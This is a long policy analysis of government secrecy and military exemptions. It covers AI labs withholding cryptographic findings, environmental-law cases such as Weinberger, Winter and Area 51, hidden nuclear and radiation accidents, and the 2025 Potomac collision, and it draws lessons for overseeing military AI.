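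The companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the affected algorithms. They have restricted access to the research and will not publish their methods.

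In the netting example, an army could retrain its model within months. Replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and governments takes years, and an attacker who learned the method could start using it at once. The attacker might also be able to read old intercepted messages. Naming the algorithm could be dangerous even without revealing the method, because a rival with a capable model would know where to search.

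Defenders can do a lot even though the public has not been told how to carry out the attack. The companies publicly disclosed that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Secrecy still keeps people from information they need. A hospital with a small technology budget cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, and Bitcoin owners cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that secures their transactions. Outsiders also cannot tell whether NSA's alarming notice or the calmer joint announcement is more accurate. NSA has a conflict of interest as well, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It might want to keep a useful flaw secret for longer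 than public safety requires, which is a good reason to have a cleared overseer review the decision.

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery differently, publishing in July an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that the findings did not affect any system in production. Publication could therefore warn people away from HAWK without exposing anyone who relied on it. The comparison suggests that a reasonable rule is to keep a method secret while many people still depend on the system it breaks, and to set a date to reconsider.

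Another way to limit the danger would be to slow the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, opposes this. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The companies similarly noted in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing such work.

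This is a strong objection to a pause, but not to temporarily keeping results secret. The people responsible for fixing a flaw can still use a method that researchers keep secret, but if researchers stop looking, the flaw remains and a foreign lab may find it first, with no warning to anyone. Confining the work to a small team would be easier to defend than stopping it because it would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also leave fewer people outside the government who could object if the NSA kept a flaw secret for too long.

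## The record of military exceptions in environmental law

US environmental law has a much longer record of secret and missing safety studies, because armed forces store explosives, burn waste and practice with loud equipment, sometimes at sites they do not want to disclose.

The central law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they act. It has no general military exemption, though many people believe it does. GAO's *Military Training* (2008) lists nine environmental laws that allow case-by-case exemptions for federal facilities, and NEPA is not among them. The military can still gain latitude by classifying its studies, asking for emergency arrangements, relying on judges to defer, and using the exemptions in separate statutes.

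### How NEPA works

An agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects must write a detailed statement of those effects and of the alternatives. It does not have to choose the least harmful alternative. If the Navy found that a new depot would endanger a nearby town, it could still build the depot unless another law forbade it. But officials would have to consider the danger first, and outsiders could usually read about it and object.

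The Pentagon's current procedures, from the Department of War (2026), have officials follow these steps:

1. Decide whether NEPA applies. It doesn't if Congress has exempted the action, or if the federal government has little control over it.
2. Look for a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as hiring staff. Officials must also check for extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to public health.
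3. If no exclusion fits and significant effects are unlikely or unknown, write an environmental assessment, a fairly short study. This may end in a published finding of no significant impact.
4. If significant effects are likely, write a full environmental impact statement and file it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Until they finish, officials may not do anything that would harm the environment or rule out reasonable alternatives.

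NEPA exempts classified material from public disclosure, but classified projects remain within its scope and still require an environmental study. The study must meet the same content requirements as a public one, and the person who decides on the project must receive it. Where practicable, officials put the secret material in appendices so that the public can read the rest. When the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review the study, officials also coordinate with EPA, so someone outside the Pentagon may see the secret parts.

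### A depot that might have held nuclear weapons

In the 1970s the Navy decided to move munitions from several places on the Hawaiian island of Oahu to a depot at West Loch. It assessed the environmental effects of building 48 earth-covered bunkers there, found no significant ones, and did not write a full environmental impact statement. Everyone agreed that the bunkers could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would not say whether they did, because that information was classified.

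Local groups sued in 1978, arguing that the assessment ignored the risk of a nuclear accident even though three air facilities were nearby. That year the Navy wrote a general study of the hazards of storing and moving nuclear weapons, which found no significant hazards but did not discuss any particular site.

An appeals court tried to satisfy both sides by ordering a "hypothetical" impact statement, in which the Navy would describe how nuclear storage at West Loch might affect the surrounding area without admitting that it planned any. Residents would have learned much of what they needed to know, and the Navy's plans would have stayed secret.

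In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the US Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's requirement that the Navy prepare a "hypothetical" environmental impact statement, because nothing in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) calls for one. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion separated NEPA's duty to consider environmental effects from its duty to inform the public, which is subject to the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it would have to write an impact statement for its own use, even though it could keep the entire statement secret.

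The Navy had to write an environmental impact statement only if it had proposed to store nuclear weapons in the bunkers, and building bunkers that could hold them was not enough. Whether the Navy had made such a proposal was secret, so the groups could not show that a statement was required. The Supreme Court concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case."

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the majority had not stated the duty to study firmly enough. He wrote that NEPA makes no exception for classified proposals and that the military must release any unclassified parts it can separate.

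The public record would look the same whether the Navy had written an excellent secret study or none at all. An overseer with a security clearance could quickly find out by asking to see the document. The ruling did not prevent Congress or an inspector from asking, but it left people living near the depot with no way to make anyone check.

### Navy sonar

Emergency arrangements and judicial deference mattered more than secrecy in a later case about sonar. Mid-frequency active sonar sends out loud pulses to find quiet submarines and may injure whales and dolphins. The Navy planned 14 exercises off southern California between 2007 and early 2009. Its environmental assessment found no significant impact, so it did not write a full environmental impact statement before the exercises began. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

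A district judge let the exercises continue with six restrictions. The Navy objected most to the two that required it to shut off the sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to cut the sonar's power by six decibels in conditions that carry sound unusually far.

The Navy then turned to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. CEQ declared "emergency circumstances" and approved alternative arrangements consisting of precautions the Navy had already adopted voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) describes other exemptions for the Navy's sonar. President Bush exempted the exercises from the law on coastal zones, and the defense secretary had twice exempted the sonar from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, first for six months and then for two years.

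The lower courts did not accept that there was an emergency. The Navy had known about the exercises well in advance, and its problem was a court order it might have avoided by writing a full statement on time.

At the Supreme Court, the justices interpreted the Navy's own harm estimates very differently. Chief Justice John Roberts emphasized that the assessment predicted only eight injuries to dolphins a year, which lookouts could probably prevent. He added that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg counted 564 predicted injuries over the whole series of exercises, plus about 170,000 behavioral disturbances. Of the predicted injuries, 436 were to beaked whales, whose local population might have been as small as 1,121.

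Most of the gap between the two injury figures comes from beaked whales. The Navy knew little about how sonar affects them, so it cautiously counted every predicted effect on them as an injury. The lack of documented injuries is fairly weak evidence of safety, because these whales spend little time at the surface, where people could notice signs of harm.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged. Roberts wrote that a group asking for such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. He added that even if NRDC had shown this, the public interest in realistic training would have outweighed the harm. He gave great weight to naval officers' statements that the restrictions would interfere with training.

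The Court did not decide whether the Navy should have written a full environmental impact statement or whether the emergency arrangement was legal, so *Winter* does not exempt the military from NEPA. But the case shows that a military agency can break the rule of studying before acting and face few consequences, since the Navy expected to finish its full statement only as the exercises were ending. The public could at least dispute the Navy's numbers, because NEPA had required the Navy to produce an assessment.

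### Waste burning at a secret base

Workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, said open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them. In the 1990s some of them, along with a worker's widow, sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main US law on hazardous waste. RCRA requires federal facilities to inventory their waste and EPA to inspect the facilities, and it requires both the inventory and the inspection report to be public.

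One lawsuit was against the Air Force. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of court. The privilege covered ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data." The government argued that even facts that looked harmless could be revealing when combined. The Ninth Circuit appeals court read classified statements in private and agreed, in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). It dismissed the claims because their very subject was a state secret, so the workers could not try to prove that there was hazardous waste at the base.

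The other lawsuit, against EPA, achieved more. After the workers sued, EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995 and gave its report to Nevada officials with suitable clearances. The Air Force submitted an inventory, and the two agencies agreed on future inspections. The judges then dismissed these claims as moot because EPA was doing what the workers had asked for.

The trial judge also ruled that RCRA has no exception for classified information, so EPA had to publish the reports unless the president exempted the base. President Clinton exempted it on September 29, 1995, but only from requirements to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The base still had to obey the waste rules and admit inspectors. By contrast, President Carter had completely exempted Fort Allen from RCRA and other environmental laws in 1980.

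An exemption under RCRA lasts a year, so presidents have to keep renewing it. The White House's renewals (2002, 2003) give the reason for the exemption in identical words. Yearly renewal makes a president take responsibility for the decision, but it may also become a formality.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998). The workers never saw the reports. Still, the case is good evidence that cleared overseers can inspect a very secret place without revealing its secrets. It also shows that they might not inspect until someone pushes them, since EPA had the duty to inspect all along and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the inspection resulted from the lawsuit.

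### The campaign for wider exemptions

The laws that do allow security exemptions vary in who decides, for how long, and whether Congress finds out. GAO gives these terms:

| Law | Who decides | Test | Duration | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act | President | "Paramount interest" of the United States | One year, renewable | Yearly report with reasons |
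| Superfund law, on cleaning up hazardous sites | President | Necessary to protect national security | One year, renewable | Within 30 days, with reasons |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Secretary of defense, after conferring with another department | Necessary for national defense | Up to two years, renewable | Within 30 days |
| Coastal Zone Management Act | President | "Paramount interest" of the United States | No limit | None |

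None of these laws gives criteria for deciding whether an activity meets the test. By 2008, the Pentagon had seldom asked for an exemption, but it had received every one it requested.

The Pentagon found the case-by-case approach too slow because it runs so many exercises. In 2002 it asked Congress for permanent changes to six environmental laws. Congress agreed to three of them over the next two years:

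- Military training may accidentally kill migratory birds, with some conservation conditions.
- The government need not designate military land as critical habitat for endangered species if a suitable management plan protects them.
- The defense secretary may exempt activities from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, and the definition of harassment is looser for military training.

Congress refused to loosen the Clean Air Act, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and the Superfund law for the military, although the Pentagon asked repeatedly through fiscal year 2008. Opponents worried more about loosening these laws than others because polluted air and leaking munitions can harm people who live near a base.

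In a 2008 audit, GAO examined the Pentagon's argument that environmental rules were making forces less ready for war. It visited 17 training sites, chosen partly because earlier work had found problems at some of them. The rules did restrict training. At Camp Pendleton in California, Marines planted flags to represent foxholes instead of digging them, and at Fort Irwin, commanders planned exercises around areas set aside for desert tortoises. But readiness data for combat units did not confirm that such restrictions hampered readiness overall. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had not made "a sound business case" for the three remaining exemptions, and the Pentagon had given no specific examples of the laws involved interfering with training.

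The audit supported the critics only in part. GAO found no cases in which the exemptions for birds and endangered species had harmed the environment, and it could not yet determine the effects of the marine mammal exemption. The Pentagon's reporting system also did not routinely record how environmental rules affected training ranges, so it could have missed some real burdens. The audit is most useful as a warning about similar claims for military AI, since an agency that wants an exemption should have to show how the rule has hindered its work.

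### New NEPA rules since 2025

For almost five decades, agencies followed CEQ's government-wide NEPA regulations. CEQ withdrew them in 2025, after President Trump revoked the order that their authority rested on. The armed services then dropped their own rules. The Department of the Army's *Environmental Analysis of Army Actions (AR 200-2)* (2025) explains that the Army's rules had only supplemented CEQ's. The Department of the Navy's *Recission of Procedures for Implementing the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) withdrew the regulations on classified projects that Blackmun had quoted.

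The Pentagon published a single set of replacement procedures on June 30, 2025. They still require officials to study classified projects and still allow emergency arrangements in consultation with CEQ. But they give officials more discretion over what the public sees. Officials may publish drafts if they think it would help, and they can decide whether to give public notice of a new categorical exclusion. The procedures also encourage officials to use categorical exclusions as much as the law allows. In September 2026 the department added detailed guidance on these exclusions.

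Courts are also less likely to intervene. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a proposed crude oil railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' decisions about what a NEPA study should cover. It also held that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as drilling that the railway might encourage. The case did not involve defense, but it gives civilian agencies some of the deference that judges already gave the armed forces. The gap between military and civilian oversight may therefore be narrowing, but only because civilian oversight is weakening.

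### Recent waivers and AI data centers

Presidents can also use security exemptions for private companies with nothing secret to protect. In 2025 President Trump exempted 148 generating units at 68 coal plants from federal limits on mercury and other toxic pollution for two years, according to NRDC's *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation’s Dirtiest Coal Plants*. That was more than a third of the country's coal units. The president had to find that the necessary technology was not widely available and that keeping the plants running would advance national security, Newsday reported. In Mother Jones' *Trump’s Toxic Pollution Exemptions Are a Gift to America’s Dirtiest Coal Plants* (2026), an Environmental Defense Fund official objected that the blanket exemption ignored the differences between plants. The exemption was much broader than the one for Groom Lake, which lifted one kind of duty at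 one base.

No AI data center is publicly known to have received a security waiver from NEPA. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) tries to speed up reviews in other ways, such as more use of categorical exclusions. In July 2026 EPA announced that the Clean Air Act's acid rain rules do not apply to power plants that sell no electricity to the grid, including those that serve only a data center. EPA was interpreting the statute, though *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) called the result an exemption. The interpretation has no expiration date, and nobody has to justify renewing it. An EPA official still cited security, telling E&E News in *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs* that American dominance in AI is "essential to national security."

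The armed forces are also offering land for data centers. The Air Force has offered about 4,700 acres at three Alaskan bases, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. In November 2026 the Army invited companies to build data centers at nine bases, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. The Army will only consider data centers that have their own power plants. If such a plant sold nothing to the grid, EPA's interpretation would exempt it from the acid rain rules.

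NEPA still applies to these leases unless a specific exclusion covers them. But WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reports that local leaders may be unable to stop data centers on bases. A commercial project may therefore be subject to less local control simply because it is on a base.

### What carries over to AI

Studying a danger before acting is as sensible for a targeting model as for a munitions depot. The main difference is that a depot changes slowly, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. The Pentagon's NEPA procedures call for a new study only if part of the project remains to be done and there are substantial changes or new information. An AI rule would also need to cover systems already in use, because developers retrain them.

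Classified annexes carry over easily to AI oversight. An Army report could describe how it tested a model and who approved it, and put the details about netting in the annex. Expiring exemptions should work too, particularly if they resemble the Groom Lake exemption, which kept inspections in place and removed only the duty to publish. To keep renewals from becoming automatic, an overseer could check each year whether the original reason still applies.

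The trigger for the duty needs more care. In Hawaii, the duty depended on whether there was a secret plan to store nuclear weapons, so outsiders could not tell whether it applied. Many AI rules have the same weakness because they depend on how an agency uses a model. A duty based on what the model can do would be easier to check, since a regulator could establish the model's capabilities without learning about any military plan. It would also cover many harmless uses, so it would have to be fairly light.

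Other features of environmental law are harder to copy. Neighbors can see smoke or find a stranded whale, although secrecy did hide pollution at nuclear weapons plants for years. People harmed by an AI system may have no such evidence, and those abroad may have no access to American courts. Private groups can also sue under NEPA and RCRA, which is how all three of these cases began, but presidential memoranda on AI normally state that they create no right to sue. EPA had the expertise and a legal duty to inspect Groom Lake, whereas no independent regulator has a comparable duty to inspect military AI.

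## Accidents in secret and exempted programs

Most environmental cases concern potential harm, whereas accident records document actual harm and can show whether secrecy contributed to it. Engineers can still learn from an accident that officials hide only from the public, but if officials hide it from the engineers too, the same fault may cause another accident.

### The crash behind the state secrets privilege

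On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report.

The Air Force refused to hand over the report, at first citing regulations that kept such reports within the chain of command. Its secretary then formally claimed privilege, stating that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The Air Force offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members instead. A district judge asked to read the report privately, and the government refused that too. The judge therefore treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000.

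In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the award by 6 to 3. Chief Justice Vinson saw a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention the secret equipment, and thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the survivors. No judge had read the report. The widows then settled for $170,000.

The Air Force kept old accident reports from the public until 1996. In February 2000 Judy Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when the crash killed her father, came across a website that sold copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. She paid $63 for the whole report. Another victim's family had twice requested records under FOIA and received blacked-out pages.

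The accident report was mostly about maintenance. *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case* (Stephens, 2003) reported that the Air Force had not carried out its own orders to modify the engines' exhaust assembly, the apparent source of the fire, and had not properly briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. The accident report contained little about the mission. It named the squadron and described an "electronics project" that needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher.

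The families sued again, alleging that Air Force officials had deceived the courts, and lost. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) explained that proving fraud on a court requires clear evidence of egregious misconduct, and that the officials' statements had an honest interpretation. The secretary had objected to releasing information about "its operation or performance." The families took "its" to refer to the secret equipment, but the appeals court thought it more naturally referred to the plane. The widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. On that reading, the Air Force was claiming that how the B-29 worked was secret, and the report did discuss that.

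The appeals court cleared the officials of fraud but did not decide whether releasing the report would have harmed national security. The trial judge in the fraud case thought details of the B-29's faults could have helped an enemy. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch disagreed in his dissent in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), writing that the report contained no state secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence."

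The government's own brief gives Gorsuch some support. In *Herring v. United States*, Justice Department lawyers wrote that they knew of no indication that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified. They were arguing that the widows could have proved their case without the report. But if everyone could know that these engines caught fire, an account of one more fire was probably not very sensitive.

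The Air Force also wanted secrecy because it feared that witnesses would be less frank with investigators if their statements could be used in court. This is a serious safety argument, and the Supreme Court later recognized a privilege for such statements. But the argument is a stronger reason to protect what witnesses say than to hide the fact that mechanics had skipped a modification.

Secrecy did not cause the crash. The Air Force had already ordered the modification, and its investigators identified the failure within months. The privilege cost the widows $55,000, and their families went about 50 years without a full account. Its use also set a useful precedent for later administrations. According to figures Gorsuch cited, the government invoked the privilege 16 times from 1961 to 1980 and at least 49 times from 2001 to 2021.

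In one of those later cases, Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the contractor TRW, alleged that the company had falsified tests of a missile defense technology that could not distinguish missiles from decoys. Stephens reports that a court dismissed the lawsuit in 2003 after the government invoked the privilege, so no jury considered whether the allegation was true.

### The hydrogen bombs at Goldsboro

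In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash and the bombs. The Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes a detailed analysis of the accident that engineers at Sandia finished in February 1961. The laboratory was responsible for much of the bombs' safety equipment. As the plane broke up, the forces pulled out safety pins that a crew member would normally have removed, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to detonation. One came down by parachute, largely intact, and didn't explode because its arming switch was still set to "safe."

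The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer did not start its high-voltage battery, and the bomb was not close to exploding. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside the switch, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate.

The Air Force's public statement was at best badly misleading. The switch on the first bomb worked as designed, which gives the reassurance some support, but the second bomb showed that a crash could turn the same kind of switch the wrong way, and identical switches had failed in other incidents. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013).

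Jones's memo became public in 2013 and the Sandia analysis in 2014, more than 50 years after the accident. The secret was not completely deep in Pozen's sense, because readers had heard that something alarming happened. Jones was correcting a popular account of the accident that had some major errors, according to Restricted Data's *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013). But readers had no official record to check the account against.

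Sandia's engineers studied the accident despite the secrecy and urged the military to speed up a program, already underway, to remove the faulty pin-pulling cords. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that four types of nuclear weapon needed urgent attention because they might detonate by accident. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, and the changes made the stockpile safer, but the same four weapons remained a concern in the 1980s. Publicity might have made officials act faster, but we can't test that.

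Better information within the government might also have helped. For a 1959 study, Sandia had to gather accident data from what the National Security Archive calls "recalcitrant armed services." The study recommended that the Pentagon set up a channel to report every accident to the civilian agency that built the weapons. When President Eisenhower discussed nuclear safety with the British prime minister in the late 1950s, even he did not know that the United States was introducing a new type of weapon with new accident risks.

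### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

The Pentagon's public list contains 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons, all between 1950 and 1980. The department prepared it after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The journalist Eric Schlosser later used FOIA to obtain a much longer internal list. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), he said that it covers about 1,000 accidents and incidents in less than ten years. Schlosser also cites a report that Sandia ordered in 1970, which Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) describes.

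The three totals measure different things:

| Count | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's public list | 1950–1980 | Events that the department classed as accidents | 32 |
| Internal Pentagon list | July 1957–March 1967 | Accidents and incidents, many of them trivial | About 1,000 |
| Report ordered by Sandia | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons involved in significant accidents and incidents | At least 1,200 |

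One event can involve several weapons, and a dented casing may count as an incident, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Department of Defense hid 97% of its nuclear accidents. The department also explained some of its omissions. For example, a warhead fell about eight feet aboard the USS *Luce* in 1966 and was dented, which the department called a significant incident rather than an accident.

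The definition is poor at separating dangerous events from harmless ones. According to Schlosser, 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, some because the bomb contained no nuclear material. Yet a lightning strike on an armed missile would not necessarily count as an accident.

The Pentagon's definition of an accident doesn't explain every omission from the public list. A few days before President Kennedy's inauguration in 1961, the pilot of an F-100 fighter at Lakenheath air base in England started the engines and accidentally dropped the plane's fuel tanks. The fuel caught fire, and flames surrounded a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb before firefighters put them out. The definition includes fires, but this one is not on the list. Schlosser says that the American and British governments both denied the accident had happened.

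Schlosser showed the internal list to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, whom he describes as Sandia's two leading safety engineers during the Cold War. Most worryingly, neither had seen it before, and they had not heard of many of the events. Both had worked on nuclear weapons for decades, so clearances alone do not explain why nobody had given them the list.

This is the best evidence here that secrecy inside a program can make accidents more likely, because engineers cannot correct a pattern they do not know about. But the evidence is incomplete. Sandia considered the Mark 28 one of the four most urgent weapons in the 1970s, so its engineers discovered at least some of the danger without the list. Nobody has shown that a particular accident would have been prevented if Peurifoy and Stevens had read the list earlier.

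### Radioactive releases from weapons plants

The plants that made plutonium for these weapons operated under a broad exemption. The Atomic Energy Commission owned them and set their safety rules, and no independent agency licensed them. Its successor, the Department of Energy, argued that RCRA, the hazardous waste law, did not apply to its weapons plants. A court rejected that argument in 1984.

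In December 1949 operators at the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive gas in an experiment called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium production, which gives off similar gases. Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it, so that its short-lived radioactivity could fade, but this time the operators waited only 16 days. They released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, which can collect in the thyroid gland and cause cancer, compared with about 15 curies in the 1979 accident at the civilian Three Mile Island reactor.

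The weather was worse than planned, and iodine settled on nearby farmland. Some plants had up to 400 times the iodine level that Hanford then considered safe for grazing animals over the long term. Nobody warned the people living there. The public found out in 1986, when the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of Hanford's records after FOIA requests and pressure from local groups and journalists.

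Secrecy contributed directly to the exposure, because neighbors who didn't know about the release couldn't ask for precautions. If the plan had been public, objections might have stopped it. But the experiment accounted for only about 1% of the iodine-131 that Hanford released. Most came from routine production in the 1940s, which was also secret. A later federal study of more than 3,000 people who grew up near the plant found no link between their estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease, though such doses are hard to reconstruct.

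The Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which shaped plutonium into bomb parts, had two major fires. In September 1957 plutonium caught fire inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. The fire spread to the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust, and plutonium escaped through the stack. Officials told the public there had been no significant contamination.

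In May 1969 a second fire did far more damage inside the plant. Flammable shielding around the glove boxes helped it spread, even though the 1957 fire had shown how easily plutonium could ignite. The plant's managers knew about the earlier fire, so ignorance of it does not explain why they failed to protect the building better. An outside inspector might have insisted on changes.

After the 1969 fire, two outside scientists, Edward Martell and Stewart Poet, tested soil beyond the plant's fence and found plutonium. Officials replied that most of it had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years, rather than from the fire. They were largely right, but they had not warned the neighbors about the leaks. Without the soil tests, residents might have kept assuming that the plutonium had stayed inside the plant.

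In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant in an investigation of environmental crimes. Its operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. By then Congress had created an independent safety board for the weapons plants. Later health studies estimated that the cancer risk to most people living nearby was small, so Rocky Flats is stronger evidence of poor oversight than of widespread injury.

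### Human radiation experiments

From 1945 to 1947, doctors working with the atomic bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it, so that they could set safe limits for workers. The patients were not expected to benefit, and there is little evidence that any of them understood what was in the injections.

In 1994 President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to examine this and other government research. The committee had access to classified records. Its 1995 report described an April 1947 memorandum in which the Atomic Energy Commission told officials to withhold, and classify as secret, documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits."

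The committee found other cases in which officials had withheld records to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. This is better evidence of abuse than anything in *Reynolds*, because the officials wrote down their motive. It also shows why a rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment needs someone to enforce it, since a requester who could not see the 1947 memorandum had no proof of the motive.

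Secrecy both contributed to the harm and hid it. The existence of plutonium was classified when the injections began, so doctors could not have told the first patients what they were receiving. That excuse no longer applied after August 1945, when the government published a history of the bomb project that discussed plutonium, and most of the injections came later. When researchers contacted surviving patients in the early 1970s, they still did not give the patients the real reason for the follow-up tests.

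Parts of the story came out over several decades. A congressional report described the plutonium injections in 1986, but most of the patients remained anonymous until the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several in the *Albuquerque Tribune* in 1993. The government later paid $4.8 million to settle claims over twelve of the people it had experimented on.

The committee identified about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974. Many used tiny amounts of radioactive material and probably hurt nobody. Secrecy made the plutonium experiments harder to challenge, but doctors in that period also mistreated patients openly and without their consent. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated and published its findings in medical journals.

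### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

An exemption can matter even when there is no classified report to withhold. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter crew was on a training flight with night-vision goggles.

Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest US airspace have had to carry a system called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position about once a second. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can let government aircraft turn it off for sensitive defense, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement missions if broadcasting would threaten the mission's security or people's safety. The exemption is sensible because anyone with a cheap receiver can track the signal. But the Army also flew routine training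 missions around Washington without broadcasting.

Investigators found that this helicopter had not transmitted an ADS-B signal for about two years, apparently because of both an equipment problem and Army policy. If a unit routinely flies with the system off, its mechanics have less reason to notice that it does not work.

The helicopter did have a working transponder, however, and the airport's controllers could see it on radar. A controller told the crew about the jet. The crew said they had it in sight and agreed to stay clear of it, but they may have been looking at a different plane.

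The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents independently of the FAA, announced its findings in January 2026. It placed much of the blame on the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing jet. The NTSB also blamed excessive reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. It found that the Army had not made sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters, and that the helicopter was flying too high.

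The NTSB did not name the missing ADS-B signal as a cause, but it found that limitations in both aircraft's collision warning systems contributed. The jet had no ADS-B In, a receiver that can use other aircraft's signals to warn pilots. The NTSB estimated that such a system could have given the jet's crew nearly a minute of warning instead of about 20 seconds. Broadcasting helps these receivers work, so limiting the exemption might still help prevent another collision.

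The FAA already had plenty of evidence that the route was dangerous. From October 2021 through December 2024, Reagan National had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions in that period when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or one for every 62 takeoffs and landings. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, or one for every 11,100.

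These figures came from unclassified records available to the FAA, a civilian regulator with full authority over the route. A secrecy rule therefore cannot explain why the FAA did not act. More transparency would have helped only if someone outside the agency had analyzed the data and pressed the FAA to move the route.

After the crash, the FAA permanently closed Route 4, which the helicopter had been using. The Pentagon limited flights near the airport to essential personnel and required ADS-B on its revised training routes, according to the House Oversight Committee (2025). The committee's investigators cited multiple near collisions in airspace shared by civilian and military aircraft and recommended that the Defense Department's inspector general review all the department's operations in US civilian airspace.

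Congress had trouble agreeing on the exemption. In December 2025, its annual defense law required military helicopters on training flights near Washington to alert nearby airliners, but allowed waivers for national security. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy objected that the provision would largely restore the conditions before the crash. The Senate then unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would narrow the exemption and require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In.

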